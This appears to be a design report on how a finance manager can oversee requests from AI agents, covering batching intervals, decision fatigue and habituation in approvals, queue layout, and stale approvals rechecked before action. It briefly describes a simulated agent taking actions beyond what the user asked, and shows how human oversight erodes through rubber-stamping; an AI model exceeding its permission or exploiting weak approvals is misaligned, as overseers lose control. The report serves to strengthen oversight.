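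Overall, batching made no significant difference to stress, accuracy on the scheduling emails or errors in the essay. But people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, were more stressed than those who scored low when emails came in a batch, though not when they were spread out. A manager who finds a list of eight decisions stressful may therefore do better with smaller batches, and she should be able to choose them.

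### Calculating the best interval

A designer can estimate how often to deliver batches by weighing interruptions against waiting. Let

- *c* be the interruption cost of one delivery, in minutes of the manager's time
- *r* be the number of requests that arrive per minute
- *w* be the cost of keeping one request waiting for one minute, also in minutes of her time
- *T* be the number of minutes between batches.

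Each batch interrupts her once, which costs *c*/*T* per minute. It contains *rT* requests on average, and each has waited an average of *T*/2 minutes, so waiting costs *rT* × *wT*/2 per batch, or *rwT*/2 per minute. The total cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + *rwT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rw*/2, to zero gives the best interval:

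*T* = √(2*c*/(*rw*))

This has the same form as the earlier approximation for spacing checks, because both balance a fixed loss against one that grows with the interval. At the best interval, the two contribute equally to the total loss, which is √(2*crw*) per minute.

Immediate delivery costs *rc* per minute, since every request interrupts her separately and none has to wait. Batching is better if √(2*crw*) is less than *rc*, which simplifies to

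*w* < *rc*/2

When *w* = *rc*/2, the best interval is 2/*r*, in which two requests arrive on average. So batching helps only if more than two requests arrive, on average, during the best interval.

### A morning with four requests an hour

Suppose an interruption takes 5 minutes of the manager's time, above the middle estimate of 3. Four requests arrive per hour, so *r* is 1/15 per minute. The agents have other work to do, so the designer sets *w* at 0.05, a quarter of the value given earlier to a minute of an idle agent's time.

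The best interval is √(2 × 5 × 15 / 0.05), or about 55 minutes, and each batch contains three or four requests. Interruptions and waiting each account for about 5.5 lost minutes an hour, 11 in total. With immediate delivery, the loss would be 4 × 5, or 20 minutes an hour.

The exact interval isn't critical. The loss would be 13 minutes an hour with batches every half-hour and 14.5 minutes with batches every two hours. With three hours between batches, though, it would rise to 19.7 minutes, and batching would save almost nothing.

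Urgent requests change the result. If every request comes from an agent that has stopped work, *w* is 0.2. If three agents have stopped for the same answer, it is 0.6:

| Waiting cost per minute, *w* | Best interval | Requests per batch | Batched, cost per hour | Immediate, cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 min | 3.7 | 11 min | 20 min |
| 0.2 | 27 min | 1.8 | 22 min | 20 min |
| 0.6 | 16 min | 1.1 | 38 min | 20 min |

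Batching is better only in the first row, because *rc*/2 is 0.17. In the second row, the two options are close, and a small design change can reverse the result. The formula counts an interruption at every batch time, even when there is nothing to deliver. If the system skips empty batches and requests arrive at random, delivering every 12 minutes would lose about 18.6 minutes an hour, slightly less than immediate delivery. In the third row, immediate delivery is still better with this change.

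An interval of 55 minutes is close to the hourly batches that had little effect in the phone experiment. Both results can be right because the formula counts minutes, while the experiment mainly recorded how people felt. Most phone notifications can also wait longer than an agent's question, so a smaller *w* would suit them. If *w* were a tenth as large, the best interval would be almost three hours. Still, the designer shouldn't promise the manager that hourly batches will make her calmer. On a day when her agents can wait, the manager could try longer intervals and compare her stress ratings.

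### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every request as equally urgent and every minute of delay as equally harmful. In practice, one request may justify an immediate interruption while three others can wait until evening. The harm from delay can also come all at once, for example when a discount or an approval expires.

It also assumes that a batch of any size interrupts the manager as much as a single request. A longer list keeps her away from her report for longer, and she may judge the last request less carefully than the first. The designer can allow for the longer absence by counting a batch as a longer interruption. If a batch counts as 10 minutes and a single request still counts as 5, the best interval is 77 minutes and the total is 15.5 minutes an hour. Batching is still worthwhile, but it saves only half as much.

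On the other hand, a fixed schedule may make each interruption less disruptive, because the manager knows when it is coming and can finish her paragraph first. She also doesn't have to reserve attention between batches for a possible interruption, as Bailey and Konstan's participants may have done.

Waiting for breakpoints saves some of the same time that batching does. With the middle estimate of 3 minutes per interruption, the best schedule delivers a batch every 42 minutes and loses 8.5 minutes an hour, compared with 12 for immediate delivery. For the same four requests, the worst breakpoint detector in the previous section, with its 10-minute limit, would lose about 8.6 minutes an hour, and a perfect one would lose 4.2. A designer with a good detector may therefore not need batches for a handful of requests, and one without a detector can get a similar benefit by sending batches at fixed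 intervals.

### Sorting requests

Requests differ in urgency, so the designer needs a rule for each one. Android Police's *Daywise schedules your notifications to help you chill out* (2019) describes a simple version for phones, an app developed at Duke University that let users mark each app's notifications as instant or batched, exempt chosen contacts from batching, and pause batching for a few hours. Sorting by sender is too crude for agents, because the invoice agent might send a warning about a doubtful payment and a routine progress report in the same minute.

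If the next batch is *t* minutes away, holding a request until then costs *w* × *t*, and delivering it now costs one extra interruption, *c*. The system can sort each message as follows:

1. **Check for a deadline.** If the manager has to act before she would see the next batch, and missing the deadline would cost her more than an interruption, the system delivers the message immediately. This includes reports of actions that she can still reverse.
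2. **Look for messages that can wait all day.** Reports go into the daily summary if she can still undo the action after reading it. So do questions whose answers nobody needs before tomorrow, which the summary should list first so that she doesn't overlook them.
3. **Compare the costs for everything else.** If *w* × *t* is greater than *c*, the system delivers the request now. Otherwise, it goes into the next batch.
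4. **Sort again when something changes.** An agent may run out of other work, which raises *w*, or find the answer itself and withdraw the question.

For example, suppose it is 10:20, batches arrive on the hour, and an interruption costs 5 minutes:

| Message | Cost of waiting until 11:00 | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will release a doubtful payment at 10:45 | An hour to recover the money | Immediate |
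| Which account codes should I use? The agent has stopped | 40 × 0.2 = 8 minutes | Immediate |
| Did the printer do one job or two? The agent has other work | 40 × 0.05 = 2 minutes | Next batch |
| I marked an invoice as a duplicate, and you can undo this until Friday | None | Daily summary |

If the question about account codes had come at 10:40, it would have gone into the next batch, because waiting would have caused a delay of only 4 minutes.

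When the system interrupts the manager, it can also offer her the other waiting requests, since she has already stopped writing her report. It should show them as a count, such as "2 more, needed by noon", so that she can go straight back to writing if she prefers. She should also be able to open the queue whenever she likes, as people in the phone experiment could open their apps.

The system should calculate urgency from deadlines and the state of each agent's work, rather than let agents label their own requests as urgent. If a quarter of the four requests an hour go out immediately and the system batches the rest, the total time lost rises from 11 minutes an hour to 14.5. If half go out immediately, it rises to 17.7, which wipes out most of the time saved by batching. Each week, the designer can check the log for immediate requests that the manager left unanswered until the next batch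 time, and batch similar requests in future.

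## Keeping judgment sound along a queue of approvals

Suppose the finance manager has meetings all afternoon and finds 24 requests from her agents at four o'clock. The third is to change a caterer's bank details, and the eighteenth is to pay that caterer £6,200. Both look ordinary, and by the time she reaches the payment she has approved more than a dozen requests without finding anything wrong. If nobody has confirmed the new account with the caterer, the money may go to a thief.

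Her judgment can change along such a queue in four ways. Any of them could lead her to approve the caterer's payment, but they would produce different patterns along the queue, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

| What changes | Why | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Deciding takes effort, so she turns to whichever answer is easiest | A drift toward the easy answer during a sitting, and a recovery after a break |
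| Habituation to approving | Request after request proves harmless, so she stops examining them | More approvals and less scrutiny over weeks, which a short break doesn't reverse |
| Influence of the previous item | She compares a request with the one before, or feels that a refusal is due | Different answers if the same requests come in a different order |
| Missing rare faults | She almost never sees a fault, so she stops looking sooner | More missed faults as faults become rarer, even when she is fresh |

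Which decision is easiest depends on the job. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, describe decision fatigue as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort. They expected family doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and opioids as the day went on, because writing a prescription is easier than refusing one. For the manager, approving is easier, because refusing means telling the agent what to do instead.

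### Parole judges and their meal breaks

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. A late-morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, roughly as many as in the manager's queue, but spent six minutes on each.

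Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then kept things as they were by refusing requests. Refusing seems to have been easier. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

This explanation works only if stronger cases didn't tend to come earlier in a session. Danziger and colleagues argue that the order was arbitrary because it depended on when each prisoner's attorney arrived, and that the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including three attorneys and a judge, and collected 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days. They reported that prisoners without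 an attorney usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for attorneys, but didn't report whether it was still as large.

A less obvious problem is that scheduling alone could make favorable rulings decline within a session. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake. She has a rough time limit for each session, and if the next case looks likely to exceed it, she takes her break first. Favorable rulings take longer, so she more often postpones cases that will end favorably. In Glöckner's example, with five minutes left, 12% of favorable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of unfavorable ones. The share of favorable rulings fell within each simulated session much as it did in the real ones.

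The effect disappeared without any foresight about the next case. But it partly returned when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and let neighboring rulings be slightly similar.

The simulation shows that sensible time management could produce the pattern, but not that it did. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker decline in newly collected data from the same setting. The decline didn't depend on whether prisoners had an attorney, and when the researchers tested several of Glöckner's predictions, they found little sign that time management was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so an independent replication would be more convincing. On this evidence, some decline is plausible, but fatigue probably doesn't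 explain all of a drop from 65% to nearly zero.

Glöckner's argument also applies to the manager's own records. If she leaves difficult requests until after a break, the last requests before each break will be easy, and her approval rate will rise even though she judges every request equally well. A designer can't conclude from this rise that she is tired.

### Tests of fatigue in medicine and finance

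Other research seems to support the idea of decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids for back pain late in the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts were less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, on days when they issued many forecasts.

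The cases may also change over the day, which makes the effect of fatigue hard to isolate. Patients who see a doctor at five o'clock may have different complaints from those who come at nine, and analysts may issue many forecasts on days when the news is hard to interpret. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) add in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that theory rarely predicts which way tired people will lean. Researchers can therefore explain almost any trend as fatigue afterward.

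To avoid this, Andersson and colleagues chose their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone service who rated how urgently each caller needed care. Their predictions were that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint, and that they would rate calls as more urgent to be safe. Out of 231,076 calls, they selected two sets in which tired and rested nurses could expect similar callers:

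- In the early afternoon, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same pool. This set contained 9,648 calls.
- The other set contained 4,940 calls from busy periods, with at least five calls before a break of 8 to 40 minutes and at least five after it.

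In every main test, the results were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. The researchers did find a fatigue-like pattern in earlier data from the same service when they used time of day as the measure of fatigue. Using that measure may explain some of the positive findings elsewhere.

The study doesn't rule out a small effect, since the researchers designed it to detect a change of about ten percentage points in a choice that people make 40% of the time. It also didn't measure whether the nurses' ratings were right, and a nurse talking to a worried caller may stay more alert than a manager approving expense claims. Still, if six hours of calls made no detectable difference, half an hour of requests is unlikely to exhaust the manager. A designer shouldn't assume that her judgment fails by the twentieth request or that eating will restore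 it.

### When approving becomes a habit

Habituation builds up over weeks, so a short break should do little to reduce it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful person would have accepted the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about the requests over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The caterer's payment would probably not prompt that extra care, because it looks like every other payment.

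Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same change in people's behavior. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed code from AI agents at least ten times on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers sorted the reviews by how many each reviewer had done before and divided them into ten groups:

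| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The busiest reviewers may account for much of the last group, so the rise for a typical person may have been larger or smaller than it looks. When Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

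Better code could account for part of this. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and all the main agents in the study received updates during 2025. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. They would also have found less to comment on, so the 22% decline in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. The same goes for the finding that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most.

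Some of the evidence suggests that approvals rose because the reviewers changed. Approvals rose with a person's own experience rather than with the date, whereas an update to the agents would reach new and experienced reviewers on the same day. The typical size of a change didn't shrink, so the agents weren't just submitting easier work. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But people may also learn with experience which tasks to give the agents, and so see better code. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which parts need checking, in which case they could comment less without missing more.

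The delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the code spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. To tell habit from deserved trust, researchers would need to know how many faulty changes people approved.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through roughly 40% of the seven. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but let through about 60%. Nearly all of these actions went ahead because a person approved them, not because a rule allowed them.

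Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Each person supervised only one simulated day, so a habit formed over many weeks can't explain why they approved so much. Many may not have recognized the extra actions as a problem, which depends on how clearly the request describes those actions.

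### How the previous request affects the next

Habituation makes people more likely to approve a request after approving many others. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) reports the opposite tendency among asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. All three groups were slightly more likely to decide against a case if they had just decided in favor of one. For asylum judges, the difference was up to 3.3 percentage points. In baseball, cameras record where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could tell that many of the affected calls were mistakes.

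They favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. People expect chance events to alternate more than they do, so a judge who has just approved two applicants may feel that a third good one in a row is unlikely. The researchers couldn't rule out that a case also looks weaker when it follows a strong one. The effect was larger after a streak, among less experienced people and when neighboring cases were similar. It was smaller when loan officers had a stronger financial incentive to be accurate.

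Even a 3.3-point effect would change fewer than one of the manager's 24 answers, so it matters less than a missed fraud. But it can hide habituation in her records, because her average approval rate reflects both. If similar requests arrive in random order, a designer can measure the effect by comparing her answers after an approval with those after a refusal. If the order isn't random, neighboring requests may get similar answers because they are related, for example because they come from the same supplier.

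### Faults that hardly ever occur

A careful, rested person can still miss a fault because she has no reason to expect one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses were slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the difference in miss rates disappeared. People had got used to pressing the key for "nothing here" and often realized their mistake a moment later. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves.

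Professionals show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed test cases into radiologists' routine breast cancer screening, where nearly all scans are healthy. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they saw the same cases in a session where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Applying these results to approvals is an inference, because a payment request isn't a picture, and looking at it longer won't show that a bank account belongs to the wrong person. The inference is plausible, though, because the manager also has to decide how long to look before she concludes that nothing is wrong.

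One way to help a reviewer catch faults is to make them less rare among the requests she reads. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are faulty, and she would miss 30% of them, or three, if she read everything. An automatic check flags 40 requests, including eight of the faulty ones. If she reads only those 40 and misses 15% of the faults in them, an average of 1.2 flagged faults get through, along with the two unflagged ones. The total of 3.2 is about the same as before, but she has read 40 requests instead of 1,000. If the check flags nine of the faulty requests, fewer faults get through than if she read everything.

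The drawback is that faults are now even rarer among the unflagged requests, at two in 960. If she keeps reading those requests too, she will probably miss most of the faults, so the designer shouldn't count on her as a second safeguard.

### What a queue makes visible

Despite these problems, seeing requests together can improve decisions. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes making each choice in isolation (narrow bracketing) from considering several together (broad bracketing). The paper argues that broad bracketing usually leads to better choices because people can take all the consequences into account, though it takes more thought.

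The manager's queue contains six supplier payments. None is large enough to worry her, but together they come to £31,000, and the company has £26,000 in its account. If the requests had reached her phone one at a time, she might have approved the first five and discovered the shortage at the sixth. The supplier paid late would then have been the one whose agent happened to finish last. The caterer's two requests are a more serious example, because she can see the risk only when the new account is shown beside the payment.

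Comparison can also make a single item easier to judge. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could judge the number of entries by comparing the two.

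A £46 taxi fare means little by itself, but it stands out beside eight fares of around £15. A manager reviewing expense claims together may also see that two employees have claimed for the same ride. But a list draws attention to whatever lines up neatly. If the screen sorts payments by amount, she may compare amounts and overlook a changed account number, so the designer has to choose which details to put side by side.

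### Laying out the queue

| Measure | What it should help with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put consequential requests first | Fatigue | Inferred |
| Show similar requests side by side | The influence of the previous request, and odd items | Tested on other judgments, inferred for approvals |
| Link requests that have a combined effect | Harm that no single request reveals | Partly tested, in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
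| Offer no "approve all" across unlike requests | Habituation | Inferred from reports of harm |
| Limit the length of a sitting | Fatigue and habituation | Modeled, not tested on people |
| Take breaks | Fatigue | Tested in other jobs, with conflicting results |
| Let her undo an approval for a minute | Slips | Tested in visual search, inferred for approvals |

Putting consequential requests first is worthwhile even though the evidence for fatigue is weak, because it has almost no downside. Suppose the manager would notice 90% of faults in the first request and two percentage points fewer in each later one, ending at 44%. Seven of her 24 requests concern money leaving the company. Each request has a 1% chance of containing a fault. A missed fault takes ten hours to fix if it is in one of those seven requests, and ten minutes otherwise. She loses an average of 14.4 minutes per queue to missed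 faults if the requests are in random order, and 7.4 minutes if the seven come first. If her judgment doesn't decline at all, the order makes no difference.

Grouping similar requests involves a tradeoff. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that people's previous decisions influenced them more when neighboring cases were alike. Showing the whole group on one screen, instead of one request at a time, might reduce this influence by letting the manager apply the same standard to all of them, but this hasn't been tested.

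A button that approves everything would undo most of this work. In 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, people had given agents blanket approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "always allow", which steadily widens what an agent may do and has no built-in way to narrow it again. A bulk approval is more defensible if the requests are of one kind, easy to reverse and small in total. The button's label should then show what the user is approving, such as "Approve 7 expense claims, £112".

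The case for capping the length of the queue comes mainly from a model. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The right cap depends on how quickly attention declines, which the model has to assume. No study in this section gives a best number. The parole judges customarily took breaks after about 8 cases in the morning and 11 before lunch, but those numbers weren't tested as limits.

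The system can move requests above the cap to a later sitting if their deadlines allow, or the manager can set rules that let the agents handle some of them alone. People seem reluctant to set such rules. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The system could suggest a rule after the manager has approved 40 taxi fares in a row, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so she should recheck a few of the 40 before she agrees.

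In a larger company, other people can share the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that reviewers work in shifts, so that they can rest, and rotate between tasks. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, along with audits of anyone who approves a long run of requests. Neither paper tests these ideas. A long run of approvals is also poor evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 24 requests in a row 29% of the time if 95% of requests deserve approval, and 79% of the time if 99% do.

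### The 24 requests

The manager's four agents have sent these requests, in the order in which they happened to finish. The designer's system rearranges them as follows:

| Group | Number | How the manager sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Money leaving the company | 7 | The six payments on one screen, with payees, accounts, the total and the bank balance; the caterer's new bank details beside its payment |
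| Emails to suppliers in her name | 2 | The full text of each, one at a time |
| Travel bookings | 2 | Side by side, with her calendar |
| Expense claims | 9 | A list by type, with the £46 fare and the two claims for one ride at the top |
| Categories for invoices | 4 | Not in the queue |

The system removes the four invoice category requests from the queue because the manager could correct a wrong category in a minute. The agent can choose the categories itself and list them in its daily report. With a provisional cap of 12 requests per sitting, the manager reviews the remaining 20 in two sittings.

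In the first, she handles the seven money requests and the two emails. She leaves the caterer's new account unapproved and calls the caterer on a number she already had, since the number on the request might belong to the thief. The system holds the payment until she has settled whether the account is genuine, so she can't approve it by accident. She then chooses which supplier to pay late, because the balance won't cover all six payments, or even the five largest.

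The travel bookings and expense claims can wait until the next morning, which gives her a break. If a fare would expire that evening, the system moves that booking into the first sitting. In the morning, she compares the two bookings, asks about the three unusual claims, and approves the other six with one button that shows their total. She can undo any approval within a minute.

This layout shows her the caterer's new account and the payment together at the start, when she has approved nothing yet and has a reason to ask about them. She still can't tell from the layout that the account is false.

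## Keeping approvals valid until the agent acts

Some of the supplier payments that the finance manager approved at four o'clock aren't due until Friday. By then, her approvals may no longer fit. A *stale approval* is one that was right when she gave it but is wrong for the situation in which the agent acts on it. Ordinary events are enough to cause one:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A price | She approves a flight at €480, and the fare rises before the agent books it |
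| A document | She approves an update to the supplier list, and a colleague edits the list first |
| A shared budget | She approves a purchase that fits the budget, and another agent spends what was left |
| The other party | She approves a payment, and the company then blocks the supplier |
| Her wishes | She approves a hotel, then decides to come home the same evening |

The blocked supplier example comes from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An agent has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and then the company blocks the supplier. The agent and its request haven't changed, so a system that checks only the request would let it through.

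### The gap between checking and acting

Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks that something is true and later acts as if it were still true. In the classic example, a program checks whether a user may change a file, then opens the file by name after someone has swapped it for another. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which may read a fact in one step and assume in a later step that it still holds.

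Attackers can exploit the gap, but it also causes problems when there is no attacker. For instance, web pages load some parts late and refresh others in the background. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents* that an agent may therefore choose a button on one version of a page and click after the page has changed.

Human approval can stretch the gap between collecting facts and acting on them from seconds to hours. The gap also starts earlier than the manager might expect. If the agent looks up a fare at 1:00, she approves it at 4:00 and the agent books it at 4:05, the fare is just over three hours old, not five minutes. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) therefore measures an approval's age from when the system collected the facts, including any time the request spends waiting for the next batch.

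In a test with live agents reported in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one session read a file and asked for approval to change it. A second session then got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval came through, the system checked who was asking, which file the request covered and whether the permission still stood. It did not check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. Only one live run reached that point, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often. In 300 scripted cases, comparing the file's version number just before writing blocked all 160 outdated changes and allowed all 140 valid ones.

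### Two requests for the last credit

A shared budget is harder to protect than a file, because two requests can conflict even when they act on different things. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Request A, for 1 credit, goes to a person for approval. While it waits, request B, also for 1 credit, goes through and brings the total to 10. The person then approves A, which fit the budget when the agent submitted it. If the system acts on that approval, the team will have spent 11 credits, 1 over its limit.

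A takes the money from one account and B from another, so a check of either account finds nothing wrong. The system has to track the team's total, and it can then handle the conflict in several ways:

| Method | Request B | Request A, once approved | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the approval as final | Goes through | Goes through | 11 |
| Recheck A before acting | Goes through | Refused | 10 |
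| Hold the budget until A is settled | Waits, then refused | Goes through | 10 |
| Reserve 1 credit for A | Refused at once | Goes through | 10 |

Rechecking protects the budget, but it wastes the person's decision when the system refuses a request she has approved. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, rechecking alone lost every pending approval, while holding and reserving lost none. Every pending request had a competitor for the same budget, so the test doesn't measure how often competition occurs. In a second test, a script ran 256 purchases at a time against shared budgets and stock. With Omnigent, an existing tool for controlling agents, an average of 107.6 purchases went through, 41.4 of them based on an out-of-date check. The researchers' own prototype let through 70.6, none of them based on an out-of-date check. The test used no live agents, and the Omnigent setup checked team budgets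 and stock before each purchase, but nothing kept the results valid afterwards.

Reserving suits anything that gets used up, such as money, hotel rooms or stock. The finance manager's account holds £26,000. If she has approved £17,000 of payments for Friday and is still checking the caterer's £6,200, the system should tell her other agents that £2,800 is available. But the £6,200 sits unused while she decides, and if she refuses the payment, another agent may have put off a purchase unnecessarily. A reservation therefore needs an end date too.

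### How quickly automated approvals expired

Shraga and colleagues measured how often verdicts on proposed actions change in five simulated systems that adjust to changing conditions: a network of connected devices, a cloud resource manager, an online marketplace that repairs its own components, an object-detection system and a job dispatcher. A program, rather than a person, judged each proposed action, then judged the same action again in the situation a few steps later.

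After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job dispatcher and 48.4% in the device network, with the other systems in between. These figures include both actions that had become acceptable and actions that had become unacceptable. A step represents a different length of time in each simulation, so the percentages can't be converted into a rate for office approvals.

These results suggest that an approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. In two of the systems, close to 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. A time limit that suits one kind of decision may therefore be useless for another.

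The researchers then tested a rule that estimates how long each approval will stay valid and blocks the action once that time has passed. Without the rule, 3.4% to 24.7% of initially correct approvals were wrong eight steps later. Among approvals the rule let through, the range was 0% to 1.8%.

A rule could achieve this by blocking almost everything, so its effect on the system's work also matters. The researchers compared performance only in the device network, where the system's average score was −960 with or without the rule. With a fixed age limit for every approval, the score fell to −1,200.

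### Estimating how long an approval will last

The rule divides a safety margin by the recent rate of change:

*h* = *m* / *v*

where

- *h* is the estimated time for which the approval stays valid
- *m* is the distance between the current value and the limit
- *v* is how much the value has recently moved per unit of time.

Suppose the manager's travel agent finds a flight for €480, and the company's limit is €500. She approves it at nine in the morning, but the agent can't book until a client confirms the meeting. The fare has been moving by about €4 an hour, so it could reach the limit in about (500 − 480) / 4, or 5 hours, and the approval should last until two in the afternoon.

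To calculate *v*, Shraga and colleagues use a moving average that weights the latest change at 10% and the previous average at 90%. They count rises and falls alike, so a fare that goes up €4 one hour and down €4 the next gets the same five hours as one that climbs steadily. They also cap *h*, because approval for a price that hasn't moved all morning would otherwise last almost forever.

The estimate fails if the fare jumps suddenly. If the cheap seats sell out at eleven and the fare goes to €560, the approval will not expire for another three hours, and an agent that relies on it will spend €60 more than the company allows. The five hours would be guaranteed only if the fare could never rise more than €4 in an hour, and if it could rise €10 in an hour, only two hours would be guaranteed.

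Recalculating every hour is of limited help because the average reacts slowly. If the fare rises from €480 to €495 in an hour, *v* becomes 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 4, or 5.1, so the estimated time for the fare to rise the remaining €5 is about an hour. If the fare kept rising at €15 an hour, it would pass the limit in 20 minutes.

The agent should therefore check a fare again just before booking, which takes a second. The estimate is more useful for planning. If the agent predicts that a flight approval given at nine probably won't still be valid by an evening booking, it should ask the client to confirm by two. The agent can also use the estimate to set an expiry for facts that are slow or expensive to check, such as a valuation. But many approvals, such as approval to email a supplier, have no number to measure.

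### From approval to action

The safest procedure combines a record, an expiry, a last check and a single use:

1. **Record what she approved and what it relied on.** For the flight, this means the route, date and maximum fare, along with the client meeting and the travel budget that justified it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, would also store the evidence she saw and the version of the company's rules that applied. If she edits a payment before approving it, the approval covers only the edited version.
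2. **Set an expiry.** It should be the earliest of the estimate, any outside deadline and a maximum that the company chooses.
3. **Recheck immediately before acting.** The system compares the record with the current facts, including whether the manager still has the authority to approve the action.
4. **Use the approval once.** The system marks it as used before it sends the payment or booking.
5. **Ask again only if something material changed.** The new request should show the difference, such as "The fare is now €515. You approved up to €500."

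Expiry can't replace the recheck. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* points out that a short time limit rejects approvals from people who take time to think, while a long one lets quick changes through. Expiry mainly guards against problems the recheck can't detect, such as a fact that nobody recorded. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) also proposes combining time limits with a check just before software goes live, but he has not measured how well the combination works.

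The recheck has to look for changes in circumstances as well as changes to the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's request, waits for approval and resumes from the same point with the same details. This stops the agent from changing the amount after the manager has approved it, but doesn't detect that the supplier has since changed its bank details. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that instead sends the action through the whole process again after approval, which rechecks permissions that may have changed during the wait.

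Even after a recheck, conditions can change in the moment before the agent acts. The best remedy is to make the check part of the action. For example, the agent can tell the booking site to buy the ticket only if it costs €500 or less, instead of looking up the fare and then booking. A database can often apply the same kind of condition to a change in a file or a budget. If an outside service doesn't accept conditions, the agent can only act as soon as possible after the recheck.

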